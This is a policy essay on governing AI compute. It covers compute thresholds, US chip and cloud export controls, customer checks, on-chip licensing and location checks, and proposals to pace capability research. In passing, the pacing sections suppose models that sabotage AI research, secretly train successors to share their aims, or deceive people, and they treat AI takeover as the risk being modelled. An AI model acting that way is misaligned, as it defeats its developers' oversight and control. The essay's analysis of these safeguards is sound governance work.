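Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that thresholds of this kind are shortsighted and likely to fail, partly because small models now regularly outperform larger, older ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, beat Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many weights and, by the 6ND formula, used about five times as much training compute. Hooker also doubts that anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale, and without such predictions, thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 are arbitrary. If governments do use compute thresholds,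 she recommends that they adjust them as the field changes and combine them with other measures of risk.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, and they don't think it should determine which precautions a developer must take. They think a threshold should be a first filter that selects models for further evaluation, and that the evaluations should decide what happens to those models. They consider compute the best measure available for this filter because it correlates with ability, a developer can calculate it before training starts, and outsiders can in principle verify it.

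Belfield adds that developers know how much compute they plan to use before training starts. But they often discover what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it, and by then someone may have stolen or misused it. He also expects the burden to be light, since only a few companies can afford frontier training runs, and each does one or two a year.

Heim and Koessler's position works well when a harmless model crosses the threshold, because its developer only has to do some tests and paperwork, which cost little compared with the training run. So it matters less that the exact number is arbitrary. Their position is weaker when a dangerous model stays below the threshold, because then nobody is obliged to examine it and no later evaluation can correct the error.

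How often that happens depends on whether dangerous abilities usually appear in the largest models first. If they do, evaluators will find the ability in a model above the line, and the government will be warned that models below the line may follow, perhaps within two years at the eight-month rate. Hooker's examples fit this picture quite well, since her small models overtook large ones from the year before but not the largest of their own time. They also show that the government has only a limited time to act before smaller models catch up. If an ability first appears in a small specialised model, or because someone found a better way to use an old one, the filter gives no warning.

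California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

### What else a law could measure

An alternative is to regulate models by what they can do. The AI Act already allows this, because a model with high-impact capabilities belongs in the systemic-risk class whatever its training compute, and the Commission can designate it. A capability threshold would catch capable models that were distilled, trained efficiently or improved through reinforcement learning. But someone has to test a model before the threshold can apply, and testing every trained or fine-tuned model would be impossible, so a regulator would still need an easy way to decide which ones to test. A developer that wanted to avoid regulation could also test carelessly, or not at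 all, and report that it had found nothing.

Laws can also set thresholds in money, which is easier to count. The earlier version of New York's law applied to models that had used more than 10^26 operations and whose compute had cost more than $100 million. At the rental prices Sastry and colleagues used, a run of 10^26 operations cost about $100 million in early 2024. As computing gets cheaper, such a run will cost less than that, and a law that requires both conditions will stop covering it. New York's present law and California's use the company's revenue instead, and only to decide which companies have heavier duties. This protects small firms from paperwork, but revenue is a poor guide to danger. A new laboratory could raise billions from investors, spend most of it on training and have almost no sales. It would have to give the state a short report on its model and notice of any disaster,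 but it would not need a safety framework.

A law could also base its threshold on total spending on AI research and development, which would cover such a laboratory. The threshold would still apply if a company changed its methods, since the company pays for experiments, reinforcement learning and inference whether or not they count as training. It would not cover a small group that fine-tunes a model someone else paid to develop.

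The number of users measures how many people a model's ordinary faults can reach. It is one of the AI Act's criteria for designating a model, and the Act presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. This criterion makes sense for misinformation or unfair treatment but makes little sense for catastrophic misuse, where a single user may be enough. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to its own staff and a few partners, so a threshold based on users would have missed one of the most capable hacking models of its time. Such a threshold would also come too late for an open-weight model.

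The California Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to change the definitions in SB 53. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Capability thresholds do badly on all three criteria, while compute thresholds do well on the first two and would do well on the third if anyone checked the figures.

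A regulator that keeps compute as its measure must still choose a threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a finding that training compute for frontier models has doubled about every six months, which is a 64-fold increase in three years. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models, and the same paper cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26. That would keep the work manageable for the regulator's unit of 36 people. But better algorithms are reducing the compute needed for dangerous abilities, so each increase in the threshold also exempts more models that can do what frontier models could do a few years earlier. A regulator could raise the threshold safely only if its examinations had shown that those older abilities were harmless, or if some other control covered the models that had them.

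## Controlling chips and cloud computing

A compute threshold doesn't limit how many chips a developer can buy. Export controls restrict access to chips, and a developer that can't get enough of them can't do a very large training run, whether or not it would obey a law regulating such runs. The United States has used these controls against China since 2022. In November 2026 it extended them to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

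### Where a government can block the supply

An AI chip passes through several companies, mostly in different countries. A company such as Nvidia designs the circuits with specialised software. A foundry, usually TSMC, prints them on silicon using ASML's lithography machines and other equipment that deposits, etches and inspects thin layers of material. Two South Korean companies and one American one make most of the high-bandwidth memory, which holds a model's weights close to the processor. A packaging company joins the processor to the memory, a manufacturer builds them into a server, and a data centre operator installs the server and may rent it out.

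A government can intervene at each of these steps. Blocking manufacturing equipment makes it hard for the other country to make its own chips, but the effect takes years. Blocking finished chips works within months, although smugglers can send these small, valuable goods through a third country. Blocking memory affects both imported and home-made chips. Only blocking rentals deals with chips already in a foreign data centre.

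Most of the steps happen outside the United States, so American law relies on the foreign direct product rule, under which goods made abroad with American technology need an American licence. The rule lets Washington stop a Taiwanese foundry from making an advanced chip for a Chinese customer. Foundries must also presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted data-centre chip. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the November rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that foundries and packaging companies now have fewer ways to rebut this presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

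### From the first controls to the H200

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for advanced chips and chip-making equipment exported to China. At first, a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded set speeds for both calculating and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the H800, which calculated about as fast as its flagship H100 but didn't need a licence because it exchanged data more slowly.

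The department closed this loophole in October 2023 by basing the limit mainly on total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. According to Blank Rome's *Breaking down the Latest National Security Tech Regulations*, the 2023 rule put stricter limits on chips for data centres than on other chips and covered more kinds of manufacturing equipment. It required licences for China and 43 other countries, and took into account where the buyer's parent company was based as well as where the chips were going.

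The Biden administration tried to go much further in its last days. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, would have set up a worldwide licensing system with tiers of countries, and also covered the weights of some advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed most of it in November 2026.

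In January 2026 the administration loosened the controls on finished chips. Until then, officials had by default refused licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200. The new rule (Federal Register, 2026) lets them decide case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users from China and seven other places. The exporter must also certify that the sales won't delay American orders, and it may ship no more than half as many units of a product to China as it ships to American customers.

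That cap could still allow a lot of computing power. If Nvidia shipped a million H200s to American customers, for example, it could ship 500,000 to China, enough for 25 machines of 20,000 chips each. Oddly, officials review a Chinese company's request for H200s case by case if the data centre is in China, but still presume a refusal if it is in Malaysia.

### Why renting escaped the rules

Export law developed around things that cross borders. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces the gap in controls on cloud computing to an advisory opinion of January 2009. The Commerce Department concluded that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014. A company exported something if it shipped a machine or let a foreigner download software,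 but not if the foreigner only sent instructions to a machine and received the results.

This made little difference for ordinary business software, but it matters a lot for AI chips because, as the researcher Lennart Heim points out in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, their user doesn't need to be near them, unlike the user of a missile. A Chinese developer could therefore rent the same chips in Norway or Malaysia that Nvidia was forbidden to sell it in Shanghai.

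Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, reports that TikTok's Chinese parent gained access to the chips through a Norwegian data centre run by the British company Nscale. The B200 is more than twice as fast as the H200. The nominal customer was a Singaporean subsidiary called Spring, which supplied 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025, yet Nscale's filings for an American stock market listing did not mention ByteDance directly.

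The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to extend export controls to cloud services, according to *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), a blog post by the infrastructure company Introl. The bill still needed the Senate's approval when the Commerce Department issued its own rule ten months later.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The new rule requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer an advanced chip anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the chip will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, which includes China. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for "significant" at a combined TPP of 12,000,000, either at one data centre or across several that are networked to work as one. The rule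 doesn't require a licence for the rental itself.

By the figures above, about 760 H200s or 330 B200s would reach the limit. At 40% of its top speed, such a cluster performs about 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second. It would need eight months to train Llama 3 70B and more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. The limit therefore applies to many customers who have far too little computing power for a frontier training run. ByteDance's 2,000 chips in Norway come to about 72,000,000 TPP, six times the limit, and could pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about nine weeks.

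The requirement also applies if a data centre bought its chips for permitted customers and later switches to Chinese customers, even if it took no part in the original sale. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The government can't recall installed chips, so its main leverage over these operators is that they will want to buy more.

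The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for buyers headquartered in the United States. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary had found a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sold there would end up elsewhere.

It is too early to know how well this works. The rule depends on what the supplier knows, and a customer can hide who owns it. The limit applies to each data centre or linked group, so a Chinese developer might still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected providers. That would be enough for running models or many small experiments, but it would be a poor way to train one large model because the chips have to exchange data constantly. The department is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster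 expects the main subjects to include the limit and how data centres are added together.

### Know your customer

A provider can only obey such a rule if it knows who its customers are. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed customer checks modelled on those banks use against money laundering. Heim, Egan and others expanded the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which proposes that cloud companies act as intermediaries between developers and the government by keeping records, verifying claims and enforcing rules.

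Before serving a large customer, the provider identifies the customer, its ultimate owners and its key staff, and finds out what it wants the chips for. The provider then counts the chip-hours the customer uses and issues warnings when the total reaches set fractions of the legal threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* explains that the provider can do this without access to the customer's data or code.

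If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and each chip has a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, a cloud customer whose chips run at 40% of top speed would need about 69 million chip-hours to reach the threshold. A customer that rents 20,000 chips uses 480,000 chip-hours a day, so it would reach a tenth of the threshold after two weeks, half after ten weeks and all of it after about 21 weeks. But the provider may not know how efficiently the customer's software runs. If the provider cautiously assumes top speed, it will expect the customer to cross the threshold after eight weeks.

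Besides chip types and internet traffic, the provider ordinarily records how the chips are connected and how much power they draw. Classifiers have used such signals to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. But suppose that 100 of 10,000 jobs are AI training and the classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job. It will flag 95 of the training jobs and 495 of the others, so about five out of six alarms will be false. The provider can avoid most of these false alarms by looking only at very large jobs. A harder problem is that nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against customers who disguise their work.

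Even with a perfect classifier, the provider could not tell whether a model is being trained on novels or on virology papers. The scheme can identify who is doing a large training run and roughly how large it is, but the government would have to ask the customer for any other details.

Under Egan and Heim's proposal, the government sets the threshold and updates it as technology changes, and providers report high-risk customers to the government. If a customer won't identify itself, or the government forbids the work, the provider stops the service. Egan and Heim see this control over service as an advantage over controls on chip sales, because a provider can precisely limit how many chips a customer uses and suspend access at any time, whereas a seller can't do anything about a chip it has already shipped.

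The scheme doesn't cover companies with their own data centres, and a customer refused by one provider can divide its work among others. Providers also have a financial incentive to accept customers they should refuse. Nscale would have found it hard to turn away a customer that supplied 73% of its revenue. Banks have the same incentive, which governments counter with audits and large fines. Cloud companies would presumably need these too.

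Biden's 2023 executive order required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, but that requirement lapsed with the rest of the order. Export rules have since brought back customer checks. The January rule makes them a condition of buying H200s for China, and the November rule requires data centres to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. Both rules apply to foreign adversaries, though, and neither would help the government notice an American company training a dangerous model.

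### Controls built into the chips

Customer checks depend on honest companies and accurate paperwork. Several proposals would design the chip itself to provide evidence or block its own use. All of them rely on cryptographic keys. A chip signs messages with a secret key that never leaves it, and anyone with the matching public key can check that a message came from that chip.

**Location checks.** A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds is at most 400 kilometres away by fibre. Southern China is roughly 2,000 kilometres away, and a reply from there would take 13 milliseconds even at the full speed of light. A quick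 reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, because its owner can't speed up the signal. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, since the owner could have delayed it.

The check assumes that nobody has extracted the secret key and put it in another device, and that the server can be trusted. It needs a network of servers near the places where chips are supposed to be, and it works badly near a border. It could make smuggling much harder, but it doesn't prevent renting, because it can't show who is using the chip. ByteDance's chips in Norway would have passed, because they were where Nscale said they were.

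The chip industry has reportedly given conflicting answers about whether the checks are practical. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview with Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, who said Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that of course they could track chips, although they never put this in writing. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

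**Signed reports.** A chip could also sign a record of the work it has done. A regulator could then add up the records from a whole cluster to check a developer's claim about the size of a training run, which nobody can do independently today. The H100 already counts its operations, memory accesses and data exchange with other chips. But these counters are meant for debugging, and the owner can access them through the firmware (the chip's built-in software), so *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers them the weakest option against a dishonest owner.

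A stronger design puts a second processor next to the AI chip, inside a sealed case that reveals tampering. All instructions and data pass through this processor, which keeps the count. One processor is easier to protect than thousands of scattered circuits, but a single successful attack on it defeats the whole scheme. Nobody has published how much it would slow the chip. The regulator also needs a full list of chips, since a developer could submit accurate reports from 20,000 chips and leave out another 5,000.

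**Renewable licences.** The most forceful proposal is a chip that stops working unless an authority keeps renewing its licence. Each licence is a signed message that allows a certain number of operations. The chip counts down with each operation and stops at zero. Each licence is tied to a new random number generated by the chip, so the owner can't reuse an old one. The scheme doesn't require an internet connection, since someone could carry the licence to the data centre on a memory stick.

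One version spreads the mechanism over 10,000 tiny blocks, each controlling an essential part of the chip. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they take up at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. An attacker would have to disable thousands of blocks instead of one, but no single enclosure protects them all.

A licence guarantees that a chip can't do much more work than the authority has allowed, as long as the authority keeps its signing key safe and the owner can't bypass the blocks. It doesn't show what the chip is computing. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose combining such licences with hard limits on operations and a worldwide register of chips, so that governments could halt all training above a certain size. They acknowledge that the hardware for this is not ready.

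*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that leading chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If they started now, that would be between 2032 and 2034. By then, other countries may be making advanced chips without metering, and the chips sold in the meantime would also lack it.

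A state with a good laboratory could probably defeat any of these devices on a chip it holds. The paper therefore argues that the devices should aim to make tampering visible, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, and leave the response to people. This seems sensible for location checks and signed reports, but it helps less with renewable licences, because an owner who has broken the lock and doesn't mind getting caught can keep using the chip. The same devices might help countries verify an agreement to slow AI development, but that would require the chip's owner to cooperate, which a smuggler has no reason to do.

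### The bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act would turn the simplest of these ideas into law. Legislators introduced it in May 2025, and a House committee approved a revised text in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the revised text. Under that version, the commerce secretary would have a year from enactment to require that covered chips sent abroad have a security mechanism that can reliably show whether anyone has diverted them. The mechanism could be software, hardware or a physical measure. Periodic inspections of the buyer's site would satisfy the requirement, so a chip might never have to report its location electronically.

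Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections give a smuggler time to move the evidence before the inspectors arrive. Nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for this reason. The objection is good, although the secretary could fix the problem by choosing a stricter mechanism. The bill also allows company attestations, but these would add little to the paperwork that smugglers already falsify.

Two other bills have moved with it. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review licences to sell advanced chips to China. The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to adopt American restrictions on equipment for Chinese chip makers. The chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip bills for the first time on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). On 9 December, the Swedish news site Techkoll's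 *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reported that all three bills were in the negotiated text of the annual defence bill, released the day before. Both chambers still had to vote on the defence bill.

### Have the controls slowed China down?

Nobody knows how many chips reach China illegally. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with 140,000 as the middle estimate. That would fill seven of the 20,000-chip machines mentioned earlier, though the chips presumably went to many buyers. Smuggling could therefore be a minor or a major source of Chinese computing power.

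The best-known suspected case is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its records in May 2025, and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, which was still open in November 2026. Johnson mentions reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, with some of the chips possibly going on to China. If the suspicions are right, American officials spent well over a year investigating while the chips were in use.

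Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had been seven months behind the American frontier on average since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. This is a small gap for a country that can't legally buy the best chips. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, the rate Carlsmith uses, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute should be more than two years behind. So either Chinese developers have had more than a tenth of the leader's compute, or they have made up for the shortage in other ways, such as better algorithms and distillation from American models.

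The seven months also don't measure what the controls achieved, because nobody can observe how Chinese developers would have done with unlimited chips. They might have been level or even ahead. The controls let some advanced chips through for most of this period. For example, DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, the chip that Nvidia designed to fit the 2022 rule.

More direct evidence comes from Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, which uses Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that the company expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses these chips entirely. The report relies on unnamed sources and describes a forecast, so it deserves some caution, but it suggests that renting the chips mattered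 a great deal and that the November rule could have a larger effect than the sales bans did.

The effect of a doubled interval between releases depends on its cause. If Moonshot makes the same progress but releases models half as often, its newest model will be three months older on average. If the progress takes twice as long, the company will fall behind by another six months every year. Only slower progress would give anyone much time to prepare for what its models can do.

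China can also make its own chips. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei, the country's leading designer, planned to produce about 600,000 of its best AI chip in 2026. A US official had told Congress three months earlier that the company could make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Even if Huawei has met its plan, its chips are slower than Nvidia's newest ones, and the restrictions on lithography machines and memory make it hard for the company to expand production. These limits are a reason to think the controls on equipment matter more in the long run than those on finished chips. But each ban on finished chips gives Huawei customers who would otherwise prefer Nvidia.

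### Safety or rivalry

The official reasons for these rules are mostly about national power. The January rule's stated aim is to maintain American "technological superiority". BIS (2026) says the November rule, written by the Treasury and the National Security Council, protects sensitive technology from uses that threaten national security. Johnson thinks growing concern about AI-assisted hacking and bioweapons is behind the change. That concern is partly about safety and partly about who does the hacking.

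A rule written purely for safety would apply to any developer that could train a dangerous model, wherever it was based, and a developer could satisfy it by testing its models and protecting their weights. Under the November rule, a Chinese company can't get a licence by taking safety precautions, and an American company can rent a million chips without taking any. The controls also don't reduce the total amount of AI computing in the world. Chips that Nvidia can't sell in China go to other buyers, most likely American developers that are already closer to the frontier.

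The controls can still make people safer by reducing the number of developers that could soon train a dangerous model. Several leading Chinese developers, including Moonshot, publish their weights, so delaying their models also delays when anyone can download the same abilities and remove the safeguards. That gives defenders more time to repair software using the restricted American models. It would also help if American developers used their lead for safety work, but the export rules don't require them to.

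The controls also reduce safety in some ways. Chinese developers have less reason to cooperate with a country that is trying to hold them back, and American licences and location checks won't cover chips that China makes itself. Rivalry also makes the controls negotiable. The January rule opened the way for H200 sales, although the chips were just as useful for training a dangerous model as they had been a month earlier. In November, after the treasury secretary complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

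## Limiting the compute spent on more capable models

Export controls limit how many chips some developers can get, but an American developer can still use most of its chips to build a more capable model as quickly as possible. In 2026, researchers and even the heads of leading AI companies began calling for limits on this, under the name "pacing". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) defines pacing as controlling when developers in one country, or worldwide, reach a specified level of capability.

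The main reason for the calls is that AI has begun to do AI research. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If models take over the rest of the work, each generation could build the next one faster than people can study it. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and a very rapid version an intelligence explosion.

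### Four kinds of limit

A full pause stops all improvement of the most capable models, including those a company uses only internally. Lifland and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, see it as a stopgap. They suggest enforcing it by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers, which an auditor could check fairly easily. Taken literally, this would leave no chips for safety research, which most supporters want the pause to make time for. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan instead defines a pause as stopping capability research while safety research continues. That kind of pause is more useful, but an auditor would have to tell the two kinds of research apart.

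Companies also keep receiving chips during a pause. If a company's compute doubles every six months, it will have four times as much after a year-long pause and will make up some of the lost time. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that a pause doesn't give people the most time at the capability levels where they need it, and recommends limits on research compute that change as models improve. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, also prefers adjusting the speed to stopping and later resuming in a worse position, but says nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice.

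A ceiling on training runs forbids any run above a set number of operations, whereas the EU and California only require extra checks above their thresholds. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a worldwide ceiling and mention 10^25 FLOP as a figure that regulatory proposals often use. Training Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 took almost four times that much. A ceiling doesn't restrict the small experiments that researchers use to find better algorithms, so a company could run a hundred experiments of 10^24 FLOP each without breaking the rule. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts revise the ceiling when tests show that a model has matched earlier performance with less compute. If the compute needed for the same performance halves every eight months, the experts would have to lower a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP to about 3.5 × 10^24 after one year.

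A cap on the share of a company's compute used for capability research covers experiments as well as the final training run. But the amount of research compute it allows grows with the company's total compute. If a company cut its share from 66% to 15% while its total compute doubled every six months, after about 13 months it would have as much compute for capability research as it did before the cut. The cap also favours companies with many customers, since every chip they buy to serve customers lets them use a little more compute for research.

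The remaining option is to restrict which models may do AI research. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. If a company finished a model in January, customers could use it at once, but it couldn't help build its successor until October. This would slow the feedback from one generation of models to the next. It would also give people nine months of experience with a model before it could sabotage AI research or secretly train the next model to share its aims. The rule would do little to slow research that people do themselves or with older models.

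### How an auditor could measure capability research

A cap on research compute requires someone to know what a company's chips are doing. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026), Dean and Larsen proposed a method they call verified compute allocation disclosures.

The company first logs every job on its chips. Each entry records the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and who started the job. For research jobs, the log also records the code and data, and any other jobs or AI agents that the job launched. For inference, it records the model, whether the company will train on the output, and a transcript unless the customer's contract forbids keeping one.

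Next, the company converts the chip-hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, so that an hour on a faster chip counts for more. AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs. Dean and Larsen count a job as capability research if it helps at all to make models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. Capability research includes experiments with algorithms, preparing training data and running AI agents that do research. The company also estimates its idle compute, such as spare chips kept ready and new chips it hasn't started using.

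The company then publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, its estimated error and any remaining discrepancies. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it didn't count as capability research, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute used by such projects were going to capability research, the sample would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time. The sample helps only if readers can tell from a project's description that it is mislabelled.

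An outside auditor checks the report. Dean and Larsen want companies to include the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial reports or other documents where a false statement has serious legal consequences.

Once the company and the auditor know the allocation, the company can change it. Dean and Larsen give this example:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
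|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer service | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The share of compute that contributes to capability falls from 66% to 20%. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, so the company could earn more in the short run even as it develops new models more slowly.

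In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think that delay would most likely be too short to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable. They published the proposal quickly and are not very confident in any of its details.

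The classification is one of the weak points. Dean and Larsen admit that capability research is hard to define and has many borderline cases. Their broad definition makes capability research harder to disguise, but it also covers some safety work, such as training a capable model to study how it deceives people. Researchers doing that work would compete for compute under the cap.

A company could also cheat by using chips it hasn't reported. Executives might lie, or employees might hide work from them. Staff who want more chips could label borderline projects in their own favor, even if no one decides to deceive the auditor. Dean and Larsen conclude that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If this means 6% of all compute, a company that reported using 15% could be using 21%.

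Even so, other limits would need something similar. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could break nearly any rule on AI research by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. A company required to use older models, for example, could run its newest one on an unreported cluster. Only a measure as drastic as switching off the chips would avoid this problem.

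### National rules and an international regime

Lifland and colleagues had proposed a stricter split in August. After a temporary pause, companies would have to spend at least 70% of their compute on customers and at least 25% on safety research. That leaves at most 5% for capability research, other internal work and idle chips, whereas Dean and Larsen suggest 15% for capability research alone. The government would adjust the shares as it measured how quickly models were improving.

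The proposal avoids having to classify research as safety research. A company could use the 25% for any research, but would have to publish all the code and results, with few exceptions. A company has little reason to use chips to develop a better algorithm if it must give the algorithm to competitors. But some safety research produces things the public shouldn't have, such as working methods for getting around a model's safeguards, so the exceptions would have to be chosen carefully.

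The nine-month rule on research models is an alternative to these shares, and Lifland and colleagues recommend choosing only one of the two. They would ultimately prefer a limit on risk itself, enforced by independent assessors. For example, a company might have to cause less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. A company just inside that limit for a year would still cause a risk of about 11%, which is high for a safety rule. But companies could then choose the cheapest way to become safer, including using less efficient algorithms that are easier to control. Nobody can measure such risks reliably, though, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that an incompetent or malicious government could abuse the assessors' judgement.

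They believe that the US government could require pacing today with almost no preparation. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project blog replies that no existing statute explicitly mentions compute allocation, frontier training runs or caps on capability. An agency would have to stretch a law written for another purpose, or Congress would have to pass a new one, which the reader doubts it could do in time. This objection concerns speed and legal authority, not whether the rules would work once Congress had passed them.

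Al Ramiah and colleagues start from the international level instead. They compare their "Compute Pause Button", which would enforce the worldwide ceiling, with income tax, where the law sets the rate, employers withhold the money and auditors later look for evasion. Similarly, governments would agree on the ceiling, use licensing and chip-based controls to block larger runs, and then inspect records for violations. They describe what a pause would need without assuming that governments are ready to agree to one.

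The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, has proposed an agreement led by the United States and China. It would limit the size of training runs and forbid research that brings superintelligence closer, including experiments that the limit alone would not cover. Larsen and Dean list the agreement among the regimes that could follow their one-year delay.

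A national regulator can send auditors into a company to read its logs and question its staff. Governments that distrust each other are less likely to allow this, so an international regime has to rely more on things inspectors can count, such as chips and large training runs. An international ceiling is therefore cruder than a national cap on research, but it also covers foreign competitors.

Governments couldn't easily verify compliance with such a regime today. David (in Somerville, 2026, *Recent work on AI workload verification*) expects that a treaty to pause training would, for now, probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work. A regime that threatens to destroy a violator's chips might also act too late, according to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. If inspectors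 needed several days to notice a violation, an intelligence explosion might already be over, or the violator might have copied the weights elsewhere.

### Who should give up the compute

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) examines whether a company should take chips for safety research from customers or from capability research. Gan models one company from when AI automates its programming until AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, with 50% of compute going to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.

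The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. The hazard λ is the chance per month that this happens, if it hasn't happened yet:

λ = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

Here h is the monthly danger of having a model of a given capability in use, k is the danger from each gain in capability, and v is the speed of those gains. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives H, and the probability of catastrophe is then

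P = 1 − e^(−H)

If the company slows its capability research, safety researchers have more time to learn before each new level, but people are exposed to the danger at each level for longer.

The speed of research rises with the square root of the compute spent on it, so a company that halves the share of its compute that goes to research works at about 71% of its former speed. It would finish 7.5 months late if its total compute stayed constant, but its compute doubles every six months, which makes up for part of the cut and reduces the delay to 4.1 months.

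Gan's formula also gives a rough check on the other proposals. Cutting capability research from 66% of compute to 15% delays the endpoint by about nine months, fairly close to Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year. Cutting it to 5%, the most the August proposal would leave, delays the endpoint by about 17 months. But a complete twelve-month pause at the start delays it by only about five months if the company keeps adding chips at the same rate. Gan points out in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) that a company that pauses reaches each later level with more compute. This supports preferring a lasting limit to a short stop.

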